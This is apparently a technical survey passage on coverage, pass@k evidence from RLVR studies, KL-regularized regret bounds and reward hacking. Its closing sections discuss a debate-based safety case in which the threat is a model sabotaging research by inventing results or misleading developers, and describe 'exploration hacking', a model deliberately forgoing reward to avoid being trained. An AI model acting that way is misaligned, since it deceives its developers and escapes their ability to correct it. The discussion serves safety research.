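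## How well do current language models cover good responses?

On standard mathematics benchmarks, a few hundred attempts by an open-weight model usually include at least one correct response, so coverage is good on most prompts. But models fail some problems hundreds or thousands of times in a row, and the theorems depend on the prompt with the worst coverage. We have little direct evidence about coverage for open-ended text, where no program can check the response.

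### Estimating p by repeated sampling

Researchers estimate p, the probability that one response to a prompt is correct, by asking the same question many times. They usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single sample from the reference policy is correct with probability p = 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23% and pass@1,024 is about 64%. With pass/fail rewards, the best policy's density ratio to the reference policy on a prompt is at most 1/p, so an estimate of p also gives an estimated upper bound on the ratio.

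An estimate from only k responses would be noisy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard remedy. They draw n responses, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then they calculate what share of all possible groups of k would contain a correct response:

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

Small values of p remain hard to measure. If all n attempts fail, we can say only that p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, calculate that 8,192 failures put p below 0.00037, which means 1/p is above 2,700 but has no upper limit. A single success in 1,024 attempts suggests a p of about 0.001, but p could be as low as 0.00005, which would make 1/p about 20,000.

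Benchmarks report averages over prompts, which can hide the hard ones. Suppose a model solves each problem in one benchmark half the time, while in another benchmark it always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 is 50% on both, but 1/p is 2 for every problem in the first and infinite for half of the problems in the second. C\* is the largest ratio over all prompts, so a single prompt with a tiny p can make it very large.

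*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Unsolved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Minerva Math | 24.4% | 80.9% | 19.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

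The model failed all 256 attempts on each of 19 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and for each of these 1/p is probably above 85. Its average of 64.5% on the benchmark would give a 1/p of only about 1.6. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report how the probability of a correct response is distributed over prompts.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) calls pass rates at large k a natural but imperfect proxy for what a base model can do. One problem is that a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest problems their base model solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems in GSM8K, but for only five of six in AIME 2024 (excluding one unclear case).

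The sampling settings also affect p. These studies use a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 95%, which both favour likely tokens, whereas Yue and colleagues train at a temperature of 1. The measured p can therefore differ from its value under the reference policy in the KL penalty.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

A related question is whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. If a trained model solves only problems that the base model also solves in a moderate number of attempts, the base model must have covered solutions to those problems.

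Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

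The loss of coverage grew with training. After 150 steps, pass@256 on held-out problems had fallen only from 69.1% to 68.3%, and on MATH-500 it was 97.2%, one point above the base model. After 450 steps, pass@256 on the held-out problems had fallen to 63.9%, while pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%.

These results mean that the base model already gave a correct response about once in a thousand attempts, or more often, on nearly every problem that the trained model solved. A C\* of only about a thousand would then be enough for most of these problems.

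With pass/fail rewards, the best policy under J never lowers the probability of a correct response, so pass@k can't fall for any k, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues note. When pass@k falls, training has not reached the Gibbs policy, as in the coverage collapse described earlier. The problems lost in training are therefore evidence about the training algorithm and don't show that the base model had poor coverage.

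### Longer training and more attempts

ProRL is an NVIDIA training recipe that runs for thousands of steps, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Its developers reported that training this long expands the set of problems a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom worked on ProRL, tested this claim by comparing the trained models with their 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, problem by problem, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts depending on the benchmark.

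The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model had missed, but it missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved 2,388. Each of the other models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more problems than it gained.

Some of ProRL's largest gains came on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. One task is to colour a graph with 20 vertices so that no two neighbours share a colour.

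| Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 88% |
| 256 | 29% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 41% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 90% | 100% |

Someone who stopped at 256 attempts would conclude that 71% of these problems were beyond the starting model, but only 10% remain unsolved after 4,096 attempts. If every problem had the same success rate p, solving 90% of them in 4,096 attempts would imply a p of about 1 in 1,800. By that estimate, training raised the success rate by a factor of about 1,600. The best policy under a fixed KL penalty would need an η of about 9.5 to achieve this.

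On other tasks, the starting model did not catch up. On boxnet, a planning task, it solved 35% of the problems in 16,384 attempts, while ProRL solved 49%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have become better at combining skills that were already partly reliable, or at giving answers in the required format.

The number of responses per prompt during training also matters. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt, but started improving again with 512. If each response has probability p = 0.001 of being correct, the chance of at least one correct response is 1.6% with 16 samples and 40% with 512. When coverage is poor, training needs more responses per prompt, so some apparent limits of RLVR may result from too little sampling.

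### The dispute in 2026

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, all of which write out long reasoning before they answer. Yang measured the net gain from problems that one model solved and the other got wrong in all eight attempts. This gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. There were 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, and 3.5% of these cases held up when Yang drew more samples or read the solutions.

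Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds with probability p = 0.1 per attempt fails all eight 43% of the time. The base model could therefore probably have solved many of the "unsolved" problems with more attempts, which makes the small gain more striking.

Yang also shows that p depends on the token limit. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from changes in how often the models finished within the limit. On one group of problems, raising the limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens increased the base model's success rate from 44% to 80%. A model that can solve a problem may therefore have a low p because its responses are too long. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes what a model outputs more than how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

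Other work finds gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary training, some became solvable, mostly early on, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Once the model has a 1/8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, pass@256 is practically 1, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still makes the model's responses less varied. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks.

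Training on problems with no successes is possible because wrong answers receive a reward of −1 instead of 0. The gradient then lowers the probability of the wrong answers the model produced, which raises the probability of other responses. However, 256 failures are weak evidence that p, the probability of a correct answer on each attempt, is near zero. A model with p = 0.002 has a 60% chance of failing all 256 times, so some of these problems may have been solvable from the start.

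The clearest evidence of expansion comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to simplify strings of symbols by known rules. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeds the 256-token limit, so the model has to combine several steps into one. The base model failed all 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, so its average p on them was below about 1 in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts, although training included only the three easier levels.

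C\* relative to the original model is therefore in the thousands or more on these problems, but the learner didn't need that many attempts at each one because it reused valid shortcuts it had found on easier problems. This is consistent with the lower bounds that contain C\*, because the hard problems used in those bounds have prompts with nothing in common. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits.

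Partial credit can also help a model learn when p is very small. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on some programming tasks where it had no success. It first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, then only for passing all of them. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The base model covered partly correct programs well enough for training to start, even though it almost never wrote a fully correct one.

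Results also depend on the choice of reference model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made existing successes more frequent. The base model's pass@k also predicted the trained model's performance.

### Small differences per token

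Part of this disagreement disappears when we look at single steps instead of whole responses. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of success falls exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 400 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 800 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the accuracy per step to 99%, it succeeds about once in 56 attempts. The problem was practically out of reach for the base model, even though training raised the accuracy per step by only 4 percentage points.

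Density ratios also multiply across tokens. If the best policy makes each token of a response 1.05 times as likely as the reference does, the ratio over 200 tokens is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Over 1,000 tokens it is about 10^21.

This limits what we can learn from comparing perplexities. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability a model gives each token, so a lower value means the text is more likely under the model. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues calculated the base model's perplexity on responses from the trained model. The values fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, and Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. The low perplexities show that typical tokens in those responses were likely under the base model. But a perplexity of 1.26 looks almost the same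 as one of 1.20 on a graph, and over 200 tokens that difference again changes the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 17,000.

### Why next-token loss is a poor guide to coverage

A developer already measures one quantity closely related to coverage, the next-token loss from pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why this loss predicts coverage badly. They define the coverage profile of a model π̂ for a target distribution π as

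Cov_N = the probability, over prompts and responses from π, that π(a|x) / π̂(a|x) ≥ N

C\* is the largest ratio, and the coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of responses whose ratio is at least N. Suppose that p is 0.1 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, and that the target policy gives only correct responses, in the same proportions as the reference. C\* is then a million, but Cov_100 is 1%. *The Coverage Principle* proves that the shortfall of best-of-N sampling is roughly Cov_N, so a few hundred draws would be enough for all but the hardest 1% of prompts.

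The next-token loss differs from the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π̂) only by a constant, and this divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio. An average can be low even when a few responses have enormous ratios. Take two models:

- Model A has a ratio of 5 on every response. Its KL divergence is log 5 ≈ 1.61, and Cov_100 is zero.
- Model B has a ratio of 1 on 90% of responses and 10,000 on the other 10%. Its KL divergence is lower, about 0.92, but Cov_100 is 10%.

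Model B has the lower loss, but with 100 attempts it would almost always miss a tenth of the responses.

The KL divergence does give an upper bound on the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ π̂) / log(N/e)

The KL bound on Cov_N is often too loose to use. If the probability ratio is 1.05 at every token of a 200-token response, the KL divergence is about 9.8. The bound then requires an N of about 10^43 to guarantee that Cov_N is below 0.1, although any N above 17,300 is enough. The KL divergence over a whole response generally grows with its length, so the bound gets worse for longer responses.

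*The Coverage Principle* tested these ideas by training models on a graph-reasoning task with a known data distribution. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, Cov_N predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did. With longer sequences, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, while coverage hardly changed. The paper also proves that next-token training can reach good coverage well before it reaches a low KL divergence.

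The coverage profile can be small even when the KL divergence and C\* are infinite. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 and does not appear in a dataset of 100 examples. The best-fitting model gives it probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. C\* is also infinite if the best policy gives the event any probability. But the coverage profile is only 0.001 for every N above about 1.

These experiments are encouraging, but they don't measure the coverage of any real language model. The coverage profile depends on the probabilities of the true data distribution, which nobody knows for human text. The theory also assumes that the pretraining data contain good responses to the task often enough. A model that imitates its data well still has poor coverage of solutions that the data almost never contain.

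### How strong is the penalty in practice?

The following table converts the KL coefficients of several training runs to η, for rewards between 0 and 1. Recent reasoning models are often trained with a much weaker KL penalty than Xiong and colleagues used, or with none.

| Training run | Coefficient | η |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 0.1 | 10 |
| Yue and colleagues, test of the penalty | 0.001 | 1,000 |
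| Yue and colleagues, main comparison of algorithms | 0 | Infinite |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | 0 | Infinite |

Yue and colleagues followed two earlier recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, in removing the KL penalty so that it wouldn't hold back learning. When they added it with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar and pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because the penalty pulls the model back towards the base model, which has better pass@128. But the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties, because with this coefficient even a divergence of 10 lowers the reward by only 0.01.

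The effective penalty can be even weaker. GRPO rescales rewards, which turns an η of 1,000 into an effective η of about 32,000 on a prompt with a success rate of 0.001. ProRL also weakens its penalty by resetting the reference model.

To see whether the bounds are informative for such runs, take the 450 training steps of Yue and colleagues. Each step used 128 prompts and eight responses to each, or about 460,000 responses in total. Suppose that rewards are linear in 512 features, so that log N is about 512, and leave out constants and logarithms of T:

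- The first batch of two-stage sampling fits into this budget only if η is below about 1.3, even with the best possible D² of 512.
- KL-UCB's regret bound is below the trivial bound of T only if η is below about 1.8.
- The bound for greedy sampling is below T only if η is below about 2.9.

Even η = 10 is outside all three ranges. At η = 1,000, the factor e^(2η) for greedy sampling is about 10^868. With no penalty, J is the expected reward, and the fast-rate theorems don't apply.

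A model trained without a penalty may stay fairly close to its base model because training stops after a limited number of steps. Yue and colleagues plot the reward, response length and entropy during training, but not the KL divergence. We can calculate a lower limit on it from the success rates. Pass@1 on their training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.36. If all prompts had the same p, the best policy at η ≈ 1.9 would achieve this gain with a C\* of only 4.3. The same calculation gives at least 6.2 for ProRL's results on the 20-vertex graphs. The true divergences are probably larger, because training also changes the style and length of responses. Xiong and colleagues cite divergences above 25.

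When a training run succeeds with a weak nominal KL penalty, the theorems applied with its actual coefficient don't explain that success, but this doesn't prove that the run needs extreme coverage.

### Which coverage conditions hold for text?

A small global density ratio is impossible for text, and a small ratio within the KL ball is almost as unrealistic. At η = 10, Zhao and colleagues' proof uses a ball of radius 20. If a typical 100-token response has probability e^(−50) under the reference policy, a policy within the ball can produce it 41% of the time, which is a ratio of about 2 × 10^21. The condition could hold for very short answers, but not for paragraphs.

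The data coverage coefficient D² is also too large to be useful if responses are unrelated. With a good reward class it could be moderate, but this is unverified. Pass@k gives no information about D², because it measures whether responses are correct, not whether their features point in the directions a reward model needs to learn. A developer who assumes linear rewards could compute φᵀΣ⁻¹φ from a model's hidden states, but finding the largest value over all possible responses would still be hard. The averaged version, D²_π\*, is easier to estimate because it only involves responses from the best policy.

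Under a strong penalty, the e^η limit keeps C\* small, even if the best policy rarely gives good responses. Under a weak penalty, a C\* of up to a few thousand is plausible for most problems in the benchmarks above. For at least some models, this bound does not hold on every prompt, because they fail some problems thousands of times.

A few prompts can make the density ratio large even when it is averaged over prompts. If one prompt in 500 has a p of one in a million, that prompt alone adds 2,000 to the average. The coverage profile is much less sensitive to such prompts, and good values are plausible for mathematics. For a target policy that gives only the reference model's correct responses, Cov_N is the share of prompts with p at or below 1/N. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH-500 imply that Cov_256 is at most about 10%. But the regret theorems use C\* or D², so a good coverage profile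 isn't enough to satisfy their assumptions.

Good token-level coverage is also plausible. The low perplexities in Yue and colleagues' test support it for typical tokens. However, the condition concerns the largest ratio for any token. Perplexity averages over hundreds of tokens, so one unlikely but essential idea in a proof would hardly change it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and tasks with checkable answers. Larger models have a higher p on the same benchmarks, but developers train them on harder problems.

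For open-ended text, a developer could estimate coverage under a learned reward by sampling from the reference model and averaging exp(ηr̂), which gives Z. If some response has an estimated reward of 1, the largest density ratio is e^η/Z. Z is easy to estimate at η = 2, because the terms vary only between 1 and 7.4. At η = 1,000, the response with the highest estimated reward in the sample determines nearly all of the average, and a single error by the reward model can make coverage look much better or worse than it is.

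## What does a small regret guarantee about the trained model?

A small regularized regret guarantees that the trained model earns nearly as much reward as any policy that stays equally close to the reference. It doesn't guarantee a high reward, because under a strong penalty even a poor reference policy can be almost optimal. The guarantee is also about the ratings the model receives, so it applies to true quality only to the extent that those ratings are reliable.

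Suppose 0.1% of a reference model's responses are correct, correct responses have a reward of 1 and all others 0, and η = 2. The best policy under J is then correct only 0.73% of the time and has a J of 0.0032. The untrained reference model has a J of 0.001, so its regularized regret is only 0.0022 per round even though 99.9% of its responses are wrong.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves a general limit on how far the reference policy can be from the optimum in problems with several steps. For a bandit, the limit is η/8, so at η = 0.4 every reference policy is within 0.05 of the optimum before any data is collected.

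### From regularized regret to reward regret

Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy, and let π° be any policy we want to compare the trained model with. Suppose the trained policy π falls short of the highest possible J by G. No policy has a higher J than π\*, so J(π°) ≤ J(π) + G. Writing out both objectives and rearranging gives

R(π°) − R(π) ≤ G + (1/η) [KL(π° ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

If π° is no further from the reference than π is, the bracket is zero or negative, so the reward shortfall is at most G, as the opening sentence guarantees. A developer can estimate KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the trained model's responses, and so can tell which policies the guarantee covers.

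To compare the model with policies further away, we can drop the last term, which only helps:

R(π°) − R(π) ≤ G + (1/η) KL(π° ‖ π_ref)

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves a version of this inequality in which π° is an expert and the reference policy imitates that expert's demonstrations.

To bring the reward shortfall below ε, we can keep each of the two terms in its bound below ε/2. For the KL term, this means setting η to about 2 KL(π° ‖ π_ref)/ε. The fast rate requires on the order of η/ε samples, which with this η becomes KL(π° ‖ π_ref)/ε², the same dependence on ε as the ordinary rate.

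If 0.1% of reference responses are correct, the policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 from the reference policy. This divergence requires η = 138 when ε = 0.1. The following table shows how many samples are needed for this and two smaller divergences, ignoring constants and the complexity of the reward class.

| KL(π° ‖ π_ref) | Share of reference responses that are correct | η | Samples at the fast rate | Samples with no penalty, 1/ε² |
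|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 2 | 40 | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | 20 | 400 | 100 |
| 6.9 | 0.1% | 138 | 2,760 | 100 |

The fast rate helps with plain reward only if the divergence is below about 1/4, which here means that the reference model is already right at least 78% of the time. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* relies on this case. More demonstrations bring the imitating policy closer to the expert, so the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, but it still grows as 1/ε².

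With a uniform reference policy over A actions, the divergence can be as large as log A and the conversion brings no improvement, which agrees with the calculation by Tiapkin and colleagues described earlier. For a learner that can test any action in any situation, Liu's sample requirement is proportional to 1/(ε × max(ε, 1/η)), which also becomes proportional to 1/ε² once 1/η is below ε.

The same substitution works for regret over T rounds. For K unrelated responses, the regularized regret is about ηK log T and the KL term adds up to T × KL/η. Ignoring factors of the KL divergence and log T, the sum is smallest when η is about √(T/K), and its minimum is of order √(KT). Ji and colleagues found that regularized regret itself changes from the logarithmic rate to the square-root rate at this same η.

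### How loose is the conversion?

An η of 138 is far more than the pass/fail example needs. At η = 9.9, the Gibbs policy is already correct 95% of the time, a shortfall of 0.05. The simple inequality is loose mostly because it drops the trained policy's own divergence from the reference policy. At η = 10, it bounds the Gibbs policy's shortfall by 0.69. Keeping that term lowers the bound to 0.048, and the true shortfall is 0.043.

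But the simple inequality is close to the actual shortfall when good responses are only slightly better. Suppose the same 0.1% of responses have a reward of 0.06 and the rest have 0. Even at η = 88, the Gibbs policy gives the good responses only 16% of the time, and its shortfall is 0.05. A developer who knows that correct and incorrect responses differ by a full point can therefore use a much smaller η than one who must allow for any gap.

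### Reward relative to the Gibbs policy

A developer may accept the Gibbs policy as the standard and still care only about reward. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines a measure for this case that compares the trained policy with the best regularized policy on reward alone, leaving out the KL penalty.

A small regularized regret doesn't make the loss in plain reward equally small. The regularized objective J is flat around its maximum, but plain reward isn't, because the Gibbs policy could always gain reward by moving further from the reference. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and η = 2. The Gibbs policy gives the better response 88% of the time. A policy that gives it 83% of the time loses 0.051 in reward but only 0.0055 in J, because its smaller KL penalty offsets most of the lost reward.

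In general, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in reward to √(ηG/2). If G falls as 1/t, this limit falls only as 1/√t. After a million rounds at η = 2, the regularized shortfalls add up to about 14, while the differences in reward could add up to 2,000. Errors in opposite directions may cancel, but here KL-UCB keeps pushing the policy towards the worse response, which has fewer ratings and so gets the larger bonus.

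### Is the regularized objective the real target?

The conversion treats the KL penalty as an obstacle to reward. The usual argument for the penalty is that the learned reward is reliable only near the reference policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes practical RLHF as moving far enough to improve behaviour, but not so far that the model exploits the reward where it is unreliable.

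We can make this precise. Let r be the average rating of a response and q its true quality. As the derivation of the Gibbs policy showed, the highest J for any reward function is (1/η) log Z. Applying this to the "reward" r − q gives, for every policy π,

E_π[q] ≥ J(π) − c, where c = (1/η) log E_ref[exp(η(r − q))]

J(π) is computed from the ratings r. The number c depends on the rating errors and on η but not on π, so a learner that maximizes J also maximizes a lower bound on true quality. If the learner's J is G below its maximum, the lower bound is also only G below its maximum.

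Suppose ratings are correct except for one response in a million, which is rated 1 too high. At η = 10, c is 0.002, so J nearly guarantees true quality. At η = 20, c is 0.31. At η = 1,000, a typical strength in recent training runs, c is 0.99, so J guarantees nothing about true quality.

This also gives a test for whether training has helped. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a reward is "hackable" if maximizing it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. In the mathematics example with η = 10, the best J is 0.704 and the reference policy's expected reward is 0.175. If the reference policy's true quality is also 0.175, a policy with small regret improves on it as long as c is below about 0.53. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*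 (2026) proves a similar lower bound on true improvement, with a penalty that depends on how far the policy has shifted and how strongly the ratings correlate with true reward.

The argument fails if rating errors can be extremely large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the errors have a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward with no more true utility than the base model. For example, suppose one in a million of the base model's responses has a rating that is too high by 10,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average rating by about 100, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.08. When Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of actual reward models, the results were consistent with light tails, for which the penalty does help. The regret theorems exclude heavy tails by assuming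 that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The penalty also ignores which ratings are uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose keeping J but replacing each uncertain reward with

r̃ = −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηr)]

where the average is over the plausible values of r. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at 0. The mean is 0.8, but r̃ is 0.70 at η = 1 and 0.16 at η = 10. A weaker penalty on the policy therefore comes with more caution about the reward. The method works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If all ten make the same mistake, r̃ equals the mistaken score.

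This defence of J is hard to reconcile with the regret theorems, which assume that ratings are correct on average and that the reward class contains the true reward. If so, the learner's errors shrink with more data, leaving less reason to distrust its estimates, but the penalty in J stays the same. To defend a fixed η, a developer has to argue either that the ratings differ from true quality, in which case c measures the risk, or that closeness to the reference is valuable in itself, for example because it preserves variety and earlier abilities.

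The choice of η is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as weakening the penalty by that factor. Two reward models can therefore rank all responses identically and still have different best policies.

Even when the optimum is fixed, the true quality of the trained model can depend on how training approaches it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares periodic resets of the reference model with a single run under a weaker penalty, which in theory has the same optimum. In the experiments, both reached similar scores on the reward model, but the runs with resets had significantly higher true reward.

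### When the reward class lacks the true reward

Even when ratings are correct on average, the learner may be unable to represent them. For this case, Hong and colleagues add a term of order ηTζ² to the regret bound, where ζ is the largest error of the best function in the reward class. They still measure regret against the Gibbs policy for the true reward, which the learner may be unable to express.

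Their algorithm is KL-UCB with ζ added to every bonus. This keeps the estimates optimistic even if the best available function is too low by ζ. The developer has to know ζ in advance, but Hong and colleagues suggest that one who doesn't could run copies of the algorithm with different guesses, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and use a standard method to choose among the copies.

The term ηTζ² is the regret of a learner that uses the best function in the class from the start. But finding that function also adds regret, which the proof appears to leave out. The learner can't reject a function whose total squared error is below about Tζ², since the best function may have an error that large. The proof accounts for this error in the size of the confidence set but not in the sum of the bonuses. Including it in the sum would multiply the misspecification term by about d, the eluder dimension.

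With d = 1,000, the correction raises the loss per round in the earlier example (η = 4 and ζ = 0.01) from 0.0004 to 0.4. The corrected term exceeds the regret from ordinary learning after about log N/ζ² rounds. For log N = 512 and ζ = 0.1, this is 51,200 rounds, about the size of a human-feedback dataset.

For problems with H steps, the stated misspecification term is ηH³Tζ². The assumption is also stronger there, because the function class must approximate the value of continuing from each step as well as the reward.

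All these terms use the worst error over every prompt and response, including gibberish that no policy produces. For future work, Hong and colleagues suggest a measure based on the responses the policy actually produces.

### Low-stakes decisions

Regret is an average measure, so it is most useful where only the average matters. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average performance counts. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

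Formally, the goal is for the total utility to be within order ρk√T of an aligned system's, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most utility a single decision can lose, and k is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect.

To apply regret bounds, Christiano measures each decision by the expected utility of taking it and then acting well forever after. The total loss is then the sum of the losses from individual decisions, even though early decisions affect later ones. This makes the problem roughly a bandit problem. The √T regret bound comes from a standard result for gradient descent on convex losses. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect a similar bound for them.

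A system can do harm even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world that changes only through thousands of small steps, where an AI could still do great damage if people couldn't understand what each step was for. Retraining requires a signal that distinguishes bad decisions from good ones, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

### A safety case based on debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge picks the winner, and the winner gets the reward. The hope is that people can judge the arguments even when they can't judge the answer directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

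Their setting is an AI company that uses a model for its own AI research. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions. Another works inside an isolated datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the model sabotages the research, for example by inventing results. The argument has four claims:

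1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The model can't cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a continuous version of the argument in which the total loss is of order

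ρk√T + ρε′T

The first part is the loss while the model adapts to deployment. The second comes from errors that remain even when the model plays the debate game well.

### What logarithmic regret would add

The loss from adaptation would be much smaller if this bound had log T in place of √T. The table gives the totals for a million decisions, in units of ρ and without constants.

| Delay k | Error share ε′ | With √T | With log T |
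|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 11,000 | 10,014 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 110,000 | 11,382 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,014 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 101,000 | 2,382 |

The improvement is largest when retraining is slow and debate is accurate. With a delay of 1 and an error share of 1%, the total falls by only 9%, because most of the loss comes from wrong answers that the judges accept.

Constant factors could cancel the advantage of a logarithmic regret bound over a √T bound. After a million rounds, log T is smaller than √T by a factor of 72, so the logarithmic bound is better only if its other factors multiply to less than 72. For KL-UCB with rewards linear in m features, these factors are about ηm², so at η = 10 the logarithmic bound is better only if m is at most 2.

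The proof bounds the loss separately for each prompt and then adds up the bonuses over whatever sequence of prompts arrives, so the prompts don't all have to come from the same distribution. A logarithmic bound could therefore still hold after the change from training to deployment, provided that one fixed reward function describes both.

Debate doesn't quite meet that condition, because a debater's reward depends on its opponent, and training changes the opponent too. The logarithmic bound for general preferences, which compares the learner with its best opponent, is closer to debate. But that bound applies to a game with a KL penalty for both players, so its equilibrium differs from that of the game in the safety case.

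### Honest answers that the reference seldom gives

The safety case depends on the number of wrong answers, but the logarithmic bound limits the total shortfall in J. If 0.1% of the reference model's answers are honest and η = 10, the Gibbs policy gives a wrong answer 4.3% of the time. Over a million decisions, it would make about 43,000 errors and have a regularized regret of zero. Reducing the error rate to 1% requires an η of 11.5.

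The average can also hide consistent failure on a small group of difficult questions. Suppose the reference model nearly always answers honestly on 99% of questions, but only once in a million attempts on the rest. At η = 10, the best regularized policy answers those difficult questions honestly only 2.2% of the time. The overall error rate is then about 1%, which might look acceptable, but nearly all the errors are on those questions. If they are about whether an experiment really worked, the model could consistently mislead its developers about something they need to know.

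A capable model might also deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, because training would reinforce the strategy if the model tried it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. The regret theorems assume that the algorithm controls which responses it samples, but an exploration bonus has no effect on a response the network never produces. The safety case therefore requires separate evidence that the model isn't giving up reward in this way. One suggestion is to use the best of many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should find. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind.

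### Rare but severe responses

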